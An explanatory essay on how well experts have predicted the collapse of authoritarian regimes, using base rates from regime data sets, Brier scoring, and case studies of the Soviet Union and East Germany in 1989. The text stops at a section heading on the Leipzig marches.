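# Predictions of Regime Collapse: Their Track Record and What It Implies for Forecasting Authoritarian Durability in the Age of AI

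## What counts as a regime's collapse, and how predictions of it are judged

An authoritarian regime collapses when the group that runs it loses power to a different group. Diplomats, intelligence analysts, scholars and journalists have tried to predict such collapses for decades, and traders on prediction markets now bet on them. The record is poor in both directions. Some governments have outlasted confident forecasts of their fall, while others that experts thought stable have fallen within weeks. Digital surveillance, and more recently AI, may have made such regimes harder to bring down, in which case past rates of collapse would overstate their current risk. To judge the forecasts or the effect of these technologies, we first need to know what counts as a collapse and how often one happens.

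The most important distinction is between a change of leader and a change of regime. In 1981 Islamic extremists assassinated the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, hoping to end the secular regime. The regime survived under Hosni Mubarak, an officer and ruling-party official from Sadat's own circle, and the same people went on governing by the same rules. Iran's regime did collapse in 1979, when mass protests drove out the Shah. Clerics seized the state, arrested most of the Shah's powerful men who were still in the country, and built a new elite from the clergy and the Revolutionary Guard.

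### Leader change, collapse and democratisation

The political scientists Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, draw the line between such cases in a data set that other scholars of dictatorship use widely. They define a regime as the basic rules, formal and informal, that fix which group leaders can come from and who influences the choice of leaders and policy. The informal rules have to count because many dictatorships keep a democratic constitution for show. The data cover 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries of more than one million people. A regime ends, for the authors, on any of these events:

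- Someone other than the incumbent or an ally wins a competitive election, and the winner is able to take office.
- A coup, uprising, civil war, invasion or other force removes the government, and a regime with different rules for choosing leaders replaces it.
- The ruling group itself changes the basic rules so far that leaders come from a different group, or a different group now decides major policy.

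A coup does not always end a regime. If the general who takes over belongs to the ousted ruler's inner circle, Geddes and colleagues record only a leader change. If the coup also hands power to officers of a different ethnic group, they record a collapse, even though soldiers govern both before and after.

Only about 45 per cent of leader changes in autocracies since the Second World War also ended the regime. More than half of the regimes that fell were replaced by another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leader changes led to democracy. An analyst who forecasts "the end of the dictatorship" may mean a change of leader, the fall of the regime or a transition to democracy, and these differ a good deal in likelihood.

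Whether a regime survives its ruler's exit depends heavily on how the ruler leaves. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor, 2016) examines all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87 per cent of cases, the regime was still intact through the following year. An autocrat's illness is therefore weak evidence of an approaching collapse, though commentators often treat succession as the moment of danger. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) examines post-Cold War leaders, excluding monarchs, who had ruled for twenty years or more, and counts all types of exit, including revolts and civil wars. A year after the leader's exit, the same regime was in power in only 45 per cent of cases, a new autocracy in 31 per cent and a democracy in 24 per cent.

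Confusing these events has misled scholars as well as pundits. Adam Przeworski and his co-authors concluded in *Democracy and Development* that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships. Geddes and colleagues point out that the data recorded unbroken stretches of autocracy, so a dictatorship that fell to another dictatorship was counted as surviving. The data therefore showed only that crises do not raise the odds of democratisation. Counting each dictator's ouster as a regime collapse causes the opposite error, underestimating durability by about half, because dictators last on average about half as long as their regimes.

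Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, start from nearly the same definition but set a lower threshold for change. Over the country-years that both data sets cover, Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic episodes, while Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes. For example, Geddes and colleagues treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as a single monarchy. Djuve and colleagues divide that period at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the 1953 coup against the elected prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddeq, after which the Shah ruled personally. They also count the ten or so weeks between the Shah's flight and the founding of the Islamic Republic as a separate regime. Their rules suit historians of institutions but are too loose for forecasting whether a country's rulers will lose power, since extending the vote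 from men to all adults can count as a change of regime. The base rates below therefore use the stricter definition from Geddes and colleagues.

### How often regimes fall

A base rate is the frequency of an event in a set of comparable cases. Here the natural unit is the regime-year, meaning one regime in one year. The documentation file *all_gwf_periods*, for the data of Geddes and colleagues, lists 57 of the 280 regimes as still in power at the end of 2010. The other 223 ended, over 4,587 regime-years, a rate of about 4.9 per cent a year.

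That average covers very different kinds of government. Geddes and colleagues sort regimes by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security forces:

- In a monarchy, a royal family does.
- In a military regime, the officer corps does, and fellow officers can restrain the man at the top.
- In a dominant-party regime, a ruling party does, and it can at times constrain the leader.
- In a personalist regime, one man does, in uniform or out of it, with a narrow group around him.

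About 2 per cent of monarchies and 13 per cent of military regimes collapse each year. Dominant-party and personalist regimes both collapse less often than military ones, but they differ in how often the regime outlasts its leader. Personalist dictatorships collapse about as often as they lose a leader, since little remains for a successor to take over. Party regimes survive changes of leader much more easily, and the gap between how often they lose a leader and how often they collapse is wider even than in monarchies.

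These rates are rough. The monarchy figure rests on 19 cases, of which 12 collapsed and seven survive. In *New Data Set*, the preprint of the article, Geddes, Wright and Frantz count hybrids of military and personal rule as military, along with regimes in which officers control elected politicians from behind the scenes. They also describe the categories as divisions of a continuum. Egypt and Tunisia before 2011 were close to the line between party and personalist rule, and a slightly different judgement would have moved them across it. An analyst's choice of which category's base rate to use is therefore debatable.

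Regimes have collapsed less often in more recent decades. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, extended the data and counted 41 collapses from 2001 to 2017, or 3.8 per cent a year. They left out cases in which a foreign army toppled the regime, as in Iraq in 2003, so the figure understates the risk for any government facing a serious threat of invasion. Over the same period, coups came to account for a smaller share of collapses and digital repression grew. How digital repression affects regime survival is a separate and harder question.

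Most political forecasts look further ahead than a year. If a regime has a chance *r* of collapsing in any one year, its chance of getting through that year is 1 − *r*, and its chance of getting through ten in a row is (1 − *r*)^10. The chance that it falls at some point in the decade is what remains:

1 − (1 − *r*)^10

If *r* is 3.8 per cent a year, the probability that a regime falls within ten years is 1 − 0.962^10, or about 32 per cent. Multiplying *r* by ten would give 38 per cent, which is too high because a regime that falls in the third year cannot fall again in the seventh.

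| Set of regimes | Annual collapse rate | Chance of collapse within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Monarchies, 1946–2010 | about 2% | 18% |
| All autocracies, 2001–2017 | 3.8% | 32% |
| All autocracies, 1946–2010 | about 4.9% | 39% |
| Military regimes, 1946–2010 | about 13% | 75% |

The formula assumes that every year carries the same risk, whatever came before. Klimm (2022), in *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach*, found some support for this by modelling how countries moved along a 21-point scale of democracy between 1800 and 2018. A country's current score alone described the data best, and adding its earlier scores did not improve the fit. But the scale measures how democratic a country is, and a change of ruling group can leave the score untouched. Klimm's model puts the median wait for a full autocracy to turn democratic at 69 years, while a constant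 risk of 3.8 per cent a year puts the median life of a particular regime at about 18 years. The gap is a fair measure of how much more often dictatorships fall than countries stop being dictatorships.

The assumption can fail for two reasons. First, regimes differ in strength, and the weak ones collapse sooner. Suppose half of them run a yearly risk of 1.6 per cent and half a risk of 6 per cent. The average is still 3.8 per cent, but the chance of collapse within ten years is 15 per cent for the stronger half and 46 per cent for the weaker half, and a regime that has already lasted fifty years probably belongs to the stronger half. Second, collapses come in waves, so a rate that holds over seventeen years can be badly wrong for any one of them. Djuve and colleagues, who also count democracies and use looser rules, find that about 20 per cent of the world's regimes broke down in 1848, and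 nearly as many in the years just after each world war. In the decades before 1914, the yearly figure stayed between 1 and 5 per cent.

### Scoring a prediction

No one can judge a forecast unless it has a defined event, a deadline and a probability. "The regime's days are numbered" has none of these, and its author can claim success whenever the regime falls. Even forecasts that look precise can be hard to judge. In early 2026 users of Polymarket, a site where people trade contracts on future events, staked more than $115 million on whether Ayatollah Ali Khamenei would be "out" as Iran's supreme leader by 28 February. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei's Time of Death Debated* (2026) reported on 3 March, four days into the Iran war, that the site had paid neither side because traders were arguing over the timeline of the attack. The contract also covered only the leader,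 so settling it would not have shown whether the regime had fallen.

Predictions go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a predicted collapse that does not happen in the stated time, and a miss is a collapse that forecasters gave little or no chance. The two trade off, so someone who warns about every shaky government will have few misses but many false alarms. A durability forecast, the claim that a regime will last, counts as a miss if it proves wrong.

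The usual measure of a probability forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier devised in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst. An analyst who gives a 90 per cent probability to a collapse that does not happen scores 0.9 squared, or 0.81. One who gives the ten-year base rate of 32 per cent scores 0.32 squared, or about 0.10.

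| Forecast of collapse within ten years | Score if the regime survives | Score if it falls | Average if 32 in 100 such regimes fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 32% | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.55 |

Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and no forecaster can do better on average than one who states the true chance. In a single case, though, a worse forecast can score better by luck. If the regime falls, the analyst who said 90 per cent scores better than the one who said 32 per cent, even if 32 per cent was closer to the true chance. One famous prediction, right or wrong, is therefore weak evidence about a forecaster's skill, and the score means little without many forecasts.

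Because regimes rarely collapse, a forecaster can be accurate without identifying any collapse. At a collapse rate of 3.8 per cent a year, predicting every year that every autocracy will survive is right about 96 per cent of the time. From 2001 to 2017, that forecast would have been right in more than a thousand regime-years and missed all 41 collapses. Its Brier score is also only slightly worse than that of a forecast using the base rate. Giving every regime a zero chance of collapse each year scores 0.038 on average, and giving each one the base rate scores 0.037.

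A good analyst can improve on the base rate by identifying which regimes are more likely to collapse. If an analyst's watch list covered a tenth of those regime-years and included 20 of the 41 collapses, regimes on the list would collapse at about 19 per cent a year and the rest at about 2 per cent. The list would be very useful to a foreign ministry, yet it would improve the average score only to 0.034, and more than four in five of its warnings would be false alarms. The percentage of correct calls is therefore nearly worthless for judging anyone who forecasts collapse, and the number of false alarms is not much better. The fair comparison is with a forecast based on the base rate alone.

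## The Soviet Union: who predicted the collapse, and for what reasons

The Soviet Communist Party had ruled for 67 years when Mikhail Gorbachev became its general secretary in March 1985. By the end of 1991 it had lost power and the country had split into fifteen states. The Party's fall was a regime collapse, but many earlier forecasters had in mind the break-up of the state, which was a separate event. Both events surprised nearly all professional Soviet specialists, though a few people had foreseen some version of them.

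### The early forecasts

| Forecaster | Date | Expected cause | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrei Amalrik, Soviet dissident | 1970 | A decaying regime breaks under a war with China | War by 1980, collapse in the 1980s |
| Emmanuel Todd, French historian and demographer | 1976 | Social and economic decay | Ten to thirty years |
| Bernard Levin, British journalist | 1977 | Secret doubters reach the top of the Party | A playful guess of July 1989 |
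| Hélène Carrère d'Encausse, French historian | 1978 | Fast-growing Muslim republics | None |
| Daniel Patrick Moynihan, US senator | 1979–80 | Stagnation, rising mortality, ethnic strain | The 1980s |
| Randall Collins, American sociologist | 1980 | Geopolitical overextension | Before the 21st century |
| Zbigniew Brzezinski, former US national security adviser | 1989 | Failure of Gorbachev's reforms | None for collapse |

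Amalrik's essay, *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, made the boldest prediction. Lipset and Bence's *Anticipations of the Failure of Communism* (1994) summarises its argument that educated professionals wanted the rule of law, workers and collective farmers resented their lot, and any halt in the rise of living standards would set off violent anger that an ossified regime could not handle. Theodore Draper pointed out in The New York Review of Books in June 1992 that Amalrik expected the crisis to come through a war with China between 1975 and 1980, which never happened. Amalrik did foresee German reunification and the rise of nationalism among the non-Russian peoples, but on 1 January 1985 his prediction would have counted as a false alarm.

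Todd based his prediction on statistics. Soviet infant mortality had begun to rise in the early 1970s, and the authorities then stopped publishing the figure. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (Trachtenberg 2018) recounts later findings by the demographers Murray Feshbach and Christopher Davis. Infant mortality rose by more than half during the 1970s, to three times the American rate, and male life expectancy fell from 67 years in 1964 to about 62 in 1982. The Soviet Union collapsed within Todd's deadline, but the deadline was generous. At a collapse rate of 3.8 per cent a year, more than a third of all autocracies would fall between the tenth and the thirtieth year after any forecast. His indicator was also a poor guide to timing. Male life expectancy recovered somewhat after 1985, during Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol, so the regime collapsed while one of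 the main signs of decay was easing.

Carrère d'Encausse correctly predicted that the nationalities would matter, but she wrongly expected the pressure to come from Central Asia, where high birth rates were shifting the population balance and Moscow had failed to assimilate the Muslim peoples. In March 1991, when Gorbachev held a referendum on keeping the Union, more than nine in ten Central Asian voters voted yes. The governments of the Baltic republics, Georgia, Armenia and Moldova refused to take part. Kazakhstan was the last republic to declare independence.

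Collins had the most systematic argument, a general theory of how states gain and lose territory. Large, rich states tend to expand at the expense of small, poor ones, and a state with enemies on few of its borders has an advantage over one with enemies on all sides. These advantages compound over decades because each conquest adds resources for the next. But a state that expands far beyond its heartland, over peoples who do not share its language or loyalties, needs more and more resources to hold each new territory, and the strain can eventually divide its rulers and bring down the central government. By 1980 the Soviet Union faced NATO on one side and China on the other, and its opponents together were far richer and more populous.

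Collins concluded, in Lipset and Bence's summary, that the Soviet Union had reached its limit and would lose the Baltic, Ukraine, the Caucasus and Central Asia once central power in Russia broke down. Collins had trouble placing the article in academic journals and finally published it in a book of essays in 1986. The list of losses was correct, and the predicted sequence was roughly right, since most republics left for good only after central power broke down in August 1991.

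The evidence that military spending strained the economy is less clear. CIA analysts calculated in 1970 that defence took about 15 per cent of national output during the Korean War and only about 9 per cent by 1960–61, just before growth slowed. Other estimates are much higher. According to a Gorbachev aide whom Trachtenberg cites, a secret briefing once put defence spending at about a third of national income.

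Levin came closest to predicting how the collapse would happen. In *The Times* in September 1977 he wrote that new faces would appear in the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, without gunfire in the streets or mass defections from the army. They would be model officials who had privately admitted the truth about their country, and one day they would recognise one another. That is close to what happened. Gorbachev kept his doubts mostly to himself for years, then confided in Alexander Yakovlev in 1983 and Eduard Shevardnadze in 1984. Both became chief allies in his reforms. Levin added that it was neither possible nor useful to guess the date, and chose Bastille Day 1989 for neatness.

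Moynihan told the Senate in January 1980 that the break-up of the Soviet empire might well be the defining event of the decade. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, two years after the decade ended. In a 1979 article he had also expected a declining Soviet Union to lash out and perhaps seize the oil fields of the Persian Gulf. Instead, it withdrew from Afghanistan and gave up control of Eastern Europe.

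Brzezinski had treated collapse as a real possibility since the 1960s. In *The Grand Failure* (1989) he described five possible futures: successful reform, protracted turmoil, renewed stagnation, a repressive coup and fragmentation. He thought protracted turmoil was the most likely for the next several years. The turmoil lasted about two years, and then a coup and fragmentation followed within months of each other.

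In *Prediction, Explanation, and the Soviet Exit from the Cold War*, the American political scientist J. David Singer recalls publishing a scenario in 1986 in which the superpowers' rivalry wound down abruptly in 1988. The year was about right, but the scenario's cause was an American nuclear strike on an East German city, to which Moscow chose not to reply.

### Why most specialists missed it

Lipset and Bence first blame political views for the failure to predict the collapse. Conservatives believed the Soviet police state was too strong to be overthrown from within, while much of the left regarded the system as a distorted form of socialism that could improve. Both groups concluded that an internal breakdown was close to impossible.

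Academic models reinforced this. Scholars of the 1950s described the Soviet Union as totalitarian, with a single hierarchy controlling every organisation, and so found it hard to imagine how serious change could begin. The pluralists who displaced them in the 1970s saw ministries, regions and professions bargaining much as interest groups do elsewhere. They could easily imagine change, but saw little need for a change of system. Jerry Hough, a pluralist at Duke University, wrote in 1988 that it was "wildly optimistic" to expect the system to shatter within five to ten years.

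Lipset and Bence also argue that scholars took the Soviet Union's survival as a given and looked for what held it together, while hostile journalists and politicians looked for what might break it. As evidence they cite a 1969 volume, edited by Brzezinski, in which 14 authors discussed the country's future. Six thought collapse a serious possibility, though not an immediate one, and four of those six were not academics. Six of the other eight were scholars. This fits their argument, but with so few authors, chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided about one time in six. Lipset and Bence also chose Levin, Moynihan and Ronald Reagan as examples after the collapse, and did not count the journalists and politicians who had expected the Soviet Union to last, or who had been predicting its end since 1917.

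Another explanation is more forgiving of the analysts. The sociologist Daniel Bell had distinguished slow social changes, which analysts can chart, from rulers' decisions, which they mostly cannot, and the Soviet collapse depended heavily on such decisions. In 1987 William Odom, a US Army general and Soviet specialist, argued that if Gorbachev wanted fundamental change, his chances of controlling it were "virtually nil". This was an excellent forecast, but Odom inferred from it that Gorbachev could not want fundamental change and must be trying to revive the old system. Cox (2009), in *Why did we get the end of the Cold War wrong?*, likewise concludes that few analysts could have predicted the events of 1989 to 1991, and that their theories led most of them to expect the system to endure whatever its problems. The popular mood was also hard to read because citizens hid their real views in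 public, a habit known as preference falsification.

Professional caution also played a part. In 1985 the Professors World Peace Academy held a conference in Geneva on "Post-Soviet Russia". Singer and several colleagues turned down invitations because the Unification Church sponsored the conference and ardent cold warriors supported it. After reading the four volumes that came out of it, Singer decided he owed the organisers an apology.

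### Did the CIA fail?

Moynihan accused the CIA of the worst failure. He wrote in 1990 that the agency had kept reporting a soaring Soviet economy, and he later introduced a bill to abolish the CIA. The charge that it misjudged the economy is separate from the charge that it failed to warn of political collapse.

On the economy, the agency's analysts saw the trouble early. Economists split a country's growth into the part that comes from adding machines and workers and the part that comes from using them better:

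*g* = *αk* + (1 − *α*)*n* + *a*

Here *g* is the growth of output, *k* of capital, *n* of the workforce and *a* of productivity, and *α* is the weight of capital in production. In 1967 the CIA estimated that Soviet growth had dropped from about 6.5 per cent a year in the late 1950s to about 4.5 per cent in the early 1960s. Productivity growth had dropped from 2.8 to 0.6 per cent, enough to explain the whole decline.

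Abram Bergson of Harvard saw that if the state keeps investing the same share of output, capital eventually grows only as fast as output. Setting *k* equal to *g* gives *g* = *n* + *a*/(1 − *α*), so without productivity gains, output growth falls to the growth rate of the workforce. Planners could keep it higher only by repeatedly raising the share of output invested, which left less for consumers or the army. By 1977 the CIA estimated that productivity had fallen in the early 1970s.

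The CIA did get some of the numbers wrong. It forecast in 1977 that Soviet growth would slow to between 2 and 3.5 per cent in the 1980s, and later put the actual figure for the early 1980s at just under 2 per cent. Berkowitz (2008), in *U.S. Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Collapse*, says the real figure was close to zero. The CIA also put the Soviet economy at 58 per cent of the American one in 1975, while the economic historian Angus Maddison later put it at about 45 per cent. Trachtenberg concludes that the CIA's estimates were probably too high, but nowhere near the three- or fourfold exaggeration that critics alleged. He adds that Moynihan's pessimistic figures of 1979 closely matched the CIA's and may have come from them.

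The CIA also made an embarrassing mistake that its critics could use against it. Its *World Factbook 1987* showed West Germany as slightly poorer per head than East Germany, because two analysts had converted their figures into dollars by different methods. The agency's statistical handbook for the same year, which used one method for both, showed West Germany as 32 per cent richer.

The political warnings are a better test, because the agency's own words carry dates:

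- **November 1985.** The intelligence agencies judged, in a joint estimate, that the country's troubles would not challenge the system of control that guaranteed Kremlin rule. They applied this to the next five years "and for the foreseeable future".
- **April 1989.** In the CIA's *Rising Political Instability Under Gorbachev* (1989), analysts judged the country less stable than at any time since Stalin's purges of the 1930s and warned that nationalist movements could tear the system apart.
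- **September 1989.** CIA analysts expected unrest whether or not Gorbachev survived, and called his long-term chances of overcoming his problems "doubtful at best".
- **November 1989.** The agencies expected the crisis to outlast the next two years but thought Gorbachev's position "relatively secure", according to the text on the history website Alpha History.
- **April 1991.** The head of the CIA's Soviet office reported that army, police and KGB leaders were preparing to use force in politics, and doubted that a dictatorship could succeed even in the short term.
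- **May 1991.** The office called the existing political system doomed, and expected a major shift of power to the republics within a year unless a coup by traditionalists blocked it.

On 17 August 1991, the day before the coup against Gorbachev began, President Bush's daily briefing warned that hardliners might feel compelled to act. Bush later noted that nobody could tell him what would happen or when.

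The CIA's record on the Soviet Union is good from 1989 on. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the agency's Soviet office from 1984 to 1989, is defending his own work in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union* (1996), but he prints long excerpts that readers can check. He concedes that the agency forecast neither the timing nor the form of the break-up, and claims only that it foresaw some kind of political confrontation.

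The 1985 estimate is harder to defend. Berkowitz and Jeffrey Richelson's *The CIA Vindicated*, in The National Interest, notes that its five-year forecast of stability ended just before the 1991 collapse. But the estimate also included the phrase "for the foreseeable future," and the forecast was already failing within the five years. By November 1990 the Party had given up its constitutional monopoly of power, and Lithuania had declared independence.

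### How slow decline turned into collapse

Economic stagnation alone was not enough to predict when the regime would fall. Western economists had understood the slowdown since the mid-1960s, and anyone who took it as a sign of imminent collapse would have been wrong for 25 years. Soviet leaders understood it too. Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin described most of the system's defects in a 1965 speech, and Trachtenberg, in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, cites Politburo transcripts from 1980 that already show anxiety about the country's relative power. The leaders chose to tolerate the decline, and they might have continued to do so under another general secretary. MacEachin recalls that shortly before Konstantin Chernenko died in 1985, the US embassy thought the Moscow Party boss, Viktor Grishin, was the leading contender to succeed him.

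Gorbachev set out to repair the system, but his early economic measures failed and officials obstructed him. In September 1988 he began moving power from the Party apparatus to the state presidency and elected councils. In 1989 voters chose most of a new national congress, though about a third of its seats were reserved for organisations under Party control. Draper compares this with 1921, when Lenin also loosened the economy to escape a crisis but banned all opposition in the same month. Gorbachev loosened economic and political control at the same time. The Party was the one institution that reached into every republic, ministry and regiment, so weakening it removed what held the country together. His deputy Yegor Ligachev warned of this in July 1989.

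Open debate and contested elections let nationalists make their case publicly just as the central government was losing control. Unrest had broken out in Kazakhstan in 1986 and in the Caucasus in 1988, and Baltic movements soon went from demanding autonomy to demanding independence. The decisive challenge came from Russia itself, where Boris Yeltsin won the presidency in June 1991 and became a rival to Gorbachev with his own electoral mandate. Gorbachev then negotiated a treaty that would transfer much of Moscow's power to the republics, due to be signed on 20 August.

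Two days before that date, a group of his own appointees in the government, army and KGB detained him and sent tanks into Moscow. Yeltsin held out in the Russian parliament building, protected by barricades and a crowd of supporters. Pavel Grachev, who commanded the airborne troops, sided with him, and the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the building. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles, but the assault never came, and the coup collapsed on 21 August. Yeltsin suspended the Party in Russia within days. Ukrainians voted for independence on 1 December, and the Soviet Union ceased to exist before the end of the month.

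In August 1991 the regime still had its army, secret police and informers, but it lacked officers willing to fire on a crowd for men whose authority they doubted. MacEachin asks whether Grachev's choice was inevitable, which no one could have determined from growth rates or mortality tables.

### What a careful forecaster would have said in 1985

At the average collapse rate for autocracies since 1946, about 4.9 per cent a year, the Communist Party had a roughly 30 per cent chance in March 1985 of losing power by the end of 1991, nearly seven years later. That estimate is too high for a regime that had already survived famine, terror and a German invasion. If the regime belonged to the more durable half, with the 1.6 per cent annual rate assumed earlier, the chance falls to about 11 per cent.

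A forecaster who looked only at communist governments in Europe would have estimated an even lower risk. By 1985 the Soviet Union and Europe's eight other communist states had accumulated more than 350 regime-years, and none of the nine governments had fallen permanently. That record is hard to reconcile with a yearly risk much above 0.8 per cent, or about 5 per cent over seven years. But Soviet tanks had kept several of these governments in place, so they were hardly independent cases.

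The signs of decay justified a somewhat higher estimate of the chance of collapse. How much higher depended on whether a leader would loosen the Party's grip, and on what would follow if he did. The economist Gregory Grossman suggested in 1963 that a partly freed economy might prove only a transitional stage, and three analysts wrote in 1966 that substantial changes, if they came, might be rapid and immeasurable in their effects. With a one-in-four chance of a reformer who dismantled Party control, a one-in-three chance that the regime would then fall in time, and a 2 per cent chance that it would fall otherwise, the total chance of collapse is about 10 per cent. These inputs are guesses, but it is hard to find inputs giving much more than 20 per cent that an honest analyst could have defended in 1985.

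A 10 per cent forecast of collapse earns a poor Brier score, 0.81, because the collapse happened. The low number was still right given what anyone could have known, and it differs greatly from the estimate of November 1985, which left no visible room for collapse.

By the spring of 1989 Gorbachev, the unlikely reformer, was dismantling the Party's powers, so on the same assumptions the forecast should have risen to about one in three, and higher once Eastern Europe's communist governments fell that autumn. The CIA's analysts moved in that direction, but in the autumn of 1990, with Lithuania claiming independence and the Warsaw Pact dissolving, Hough was still sure that Gorbachev would stay in power until at least 1995.

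## East Germany in 1989: heavy surveillance and an unforeseen collapse

The Socialist Unity Party, East Germany's ruling communist party, watched its citizens more closely than the Soviet Communist Party watched its own, and it lost power sooner. In January 1989 its leader, Erich Honecker, said the Berlin Wall would still stand in fifty or even a hundred years if the reasons for it remained. By mid-November East Germans were crossing it freely. The case counts against the view that detailed information about citizens keeps a regime safe or makes its fall foreseeable.

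### What the secret police knew

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators by 1988, according to BStU, the agency that took over its files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) puts the country's population at 16 million. That is about one full-time employee for every 176 residents, or one employee or collaborator for every 57.

Stasi officers knew the organised opposition well. On 1 June 1989 they reported to the leadership that there were about 160 dissident groups, with some 2,500 members and a hard core of about 60. On 31 August the minister, Erich Mielke, asked his regional commanders whether another 17 June was about to break out. He meant the revolt of 1953, in which half a million people took part before the authorities crushed it by force (Lohmann 1997, *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*). A colonel from Gera answered that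 it would not happen, because the Stasi was there to prevent it.

Officers also reported that even long-standing Party members were losing faith. *German Reunification* describes East Berliners buying a published collection of these reports from the backs of trucks in March 1990. Honecker was also warned about the economy, but he ignored the warnings, according to Major (2014) in *Excerpt from Behind the Berlin Wall*.

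So the leaders had the names of their opponents and a fair idea of the public mood, but no estimate of how many other people would join the 2,500 if joining began to look safe.

### From the Hungarian border to the Wall

Hungary's reformist government began dismantling its border fence with Austria in May 1989 and let East Germans cross freely from 11 September. Thousands more crowded into the West German embassy in Prague. The historian Gale Stokes argues in *What do you think led to the unrest in East Germany?* that this exodus did much to set off the unrest at home. About 344,000 people left East Germany in 1989, roughly 2 per cent of the population. On 3 October the government closed the border with Czechoslovakia, and protest became the main outlet for people who could no longer leave.

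Protesters already had a regular time and place to gather, because a congregation had met on Mondays since the early 1980s to pray for peace at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig. Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* reports that about 1,200 people gathered there on 4 September, with Stasi agents present. The crowds marched every Monday from 25 September until 18 December.

| Monday in 1989 | Approximate crowd in Leipzig |
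|---|---|
| 4 September | 1,200 |
| 25 September | 5,000 to 8,000 |
| 2 October | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| 9 October | 70,000 |
| 16 October | More than 100,000 |
| 6 November | More than 300,000 |

The decisive Monday protest in Leipzig was on 9 October. East German leaders had publicly approved of the Chinese army's killing of protesters in Beijing that June, and on 6 October a Leipzig newspaper printed a militia commander's threat to defend socialism with weapons if necessary. About 8,000 police, soldiers, Stasi men and militia stood ready, and hospitals had prepared for casualties. That evening the conductor Kurt Masur and five others, three of them local Party officials, appealed for calm over the city's loudspeakers.

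When some 70,000 people marched, Helmut Hackenberg, the acting Party chief in Leipzig, telephoned Egon Krenz, the Politburo member responsible for security, and got no clear answer. Hackenberg then ordered his forces to pull back and defend only themselves. Krenz later claimed much of the credit, but he had called back to approve the decision only after the crowd had passed. Soviet troops stayed in their barracks, in keeping with Gorbachev's refusal to intervene.

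Opp, Voss and Gern (1995) report in *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* that nobody had organised the gathering on Karl Marx Square that evening. Dale draws on their surveys in *East Germany 1989* and reports that the opposition groups, on which the Stasi had concentrated, did very little to bring other people into the protests.

The Politburo removed Honecker on 17 October and put Krenz in his place. On 9 November a Party spokesman, Günter Schabowski, read out new travel rules at a press conference and said, wrongly, that they took effect at once. Crowds went to the checkpoints. Harald Jäger, the officer in charge at Bornholmer Strasse, got no usable instructions from his superiors and opened the gate against orders. He worked for the Stasi, which staffed passport control. The Party gave up its constitutional monopoly of power on 1 December and lost a free election the following March.

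### Why so many people joined at once

The economist Timur Kuran had published a theory of unforeseen revolutions before the Wall fell. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) used it to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions had surprised nearly everyone, including the people who led them. *Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) then applied it to Eastern Europe.

In the theory, each person has a private preference, which they would express in a secret ballot, and a public preference, which they show to others. The public preference depends on the rewards and punishments that others give for taking a political side, which grow stronger as more people join that side, and on the psychological strain of hiding one's real opinion. People ignore their own effect on the outcome because one person in a large country has almost none.

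Let *x* be a person's private preference, from 0 for full support of the government to 1 for full support of the opposition, and let *S* be the share of the population that the person expects to side with the opposition. He or she joins the opposition when

*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)

Here *F* and *f* are the rewards that the opposition and the government give their supporters, and each grows with the size of its camp. *N* is the satisfaction of speaking honestly. As *S* rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so each person has a threshold, the size of opposition at which he or she switches sides.

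In the simplest version, each function equals its own argument, and the condition reduces to *S* > 1 − *x*. Someone at 0.9 on the scale joins once more than a tenth of the population has joined. If opponents also expect a punishment *p*, the threshold becomes 1 − *x* + *p*/2. Anything that makes punishment look less likely therefore lowers everyone's threshold, even if nobody's private opinion changes.

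A group of ten shows how much can depend on one person. Suppose each joins a protest once a certain number of others have joined:

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, first group | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Threshold, second group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

In the first group, person 1 protests alone, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people. In the second group, person 2 needs only one other protester and joins, which is enough for person 3, and so on until all ten are protesting. The average threshold has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5, a change no opinion poll would pick up. If a general fall in fear had lowered every threshold above zero by one, all ten people in the first group would have protested too.

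Kuran also had the Allensbach institute, a West German polling organisation, ask East Germans in a February and March 1990 survey whether they had expected such a revolution a year earlier. Five per cent said yes, 18 per cent said yes but not so fast, and 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise. The share who foresaw it was probably even smaller, since people who know how an event turned out tend to overstate how far they expected it.

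### The marches as signals

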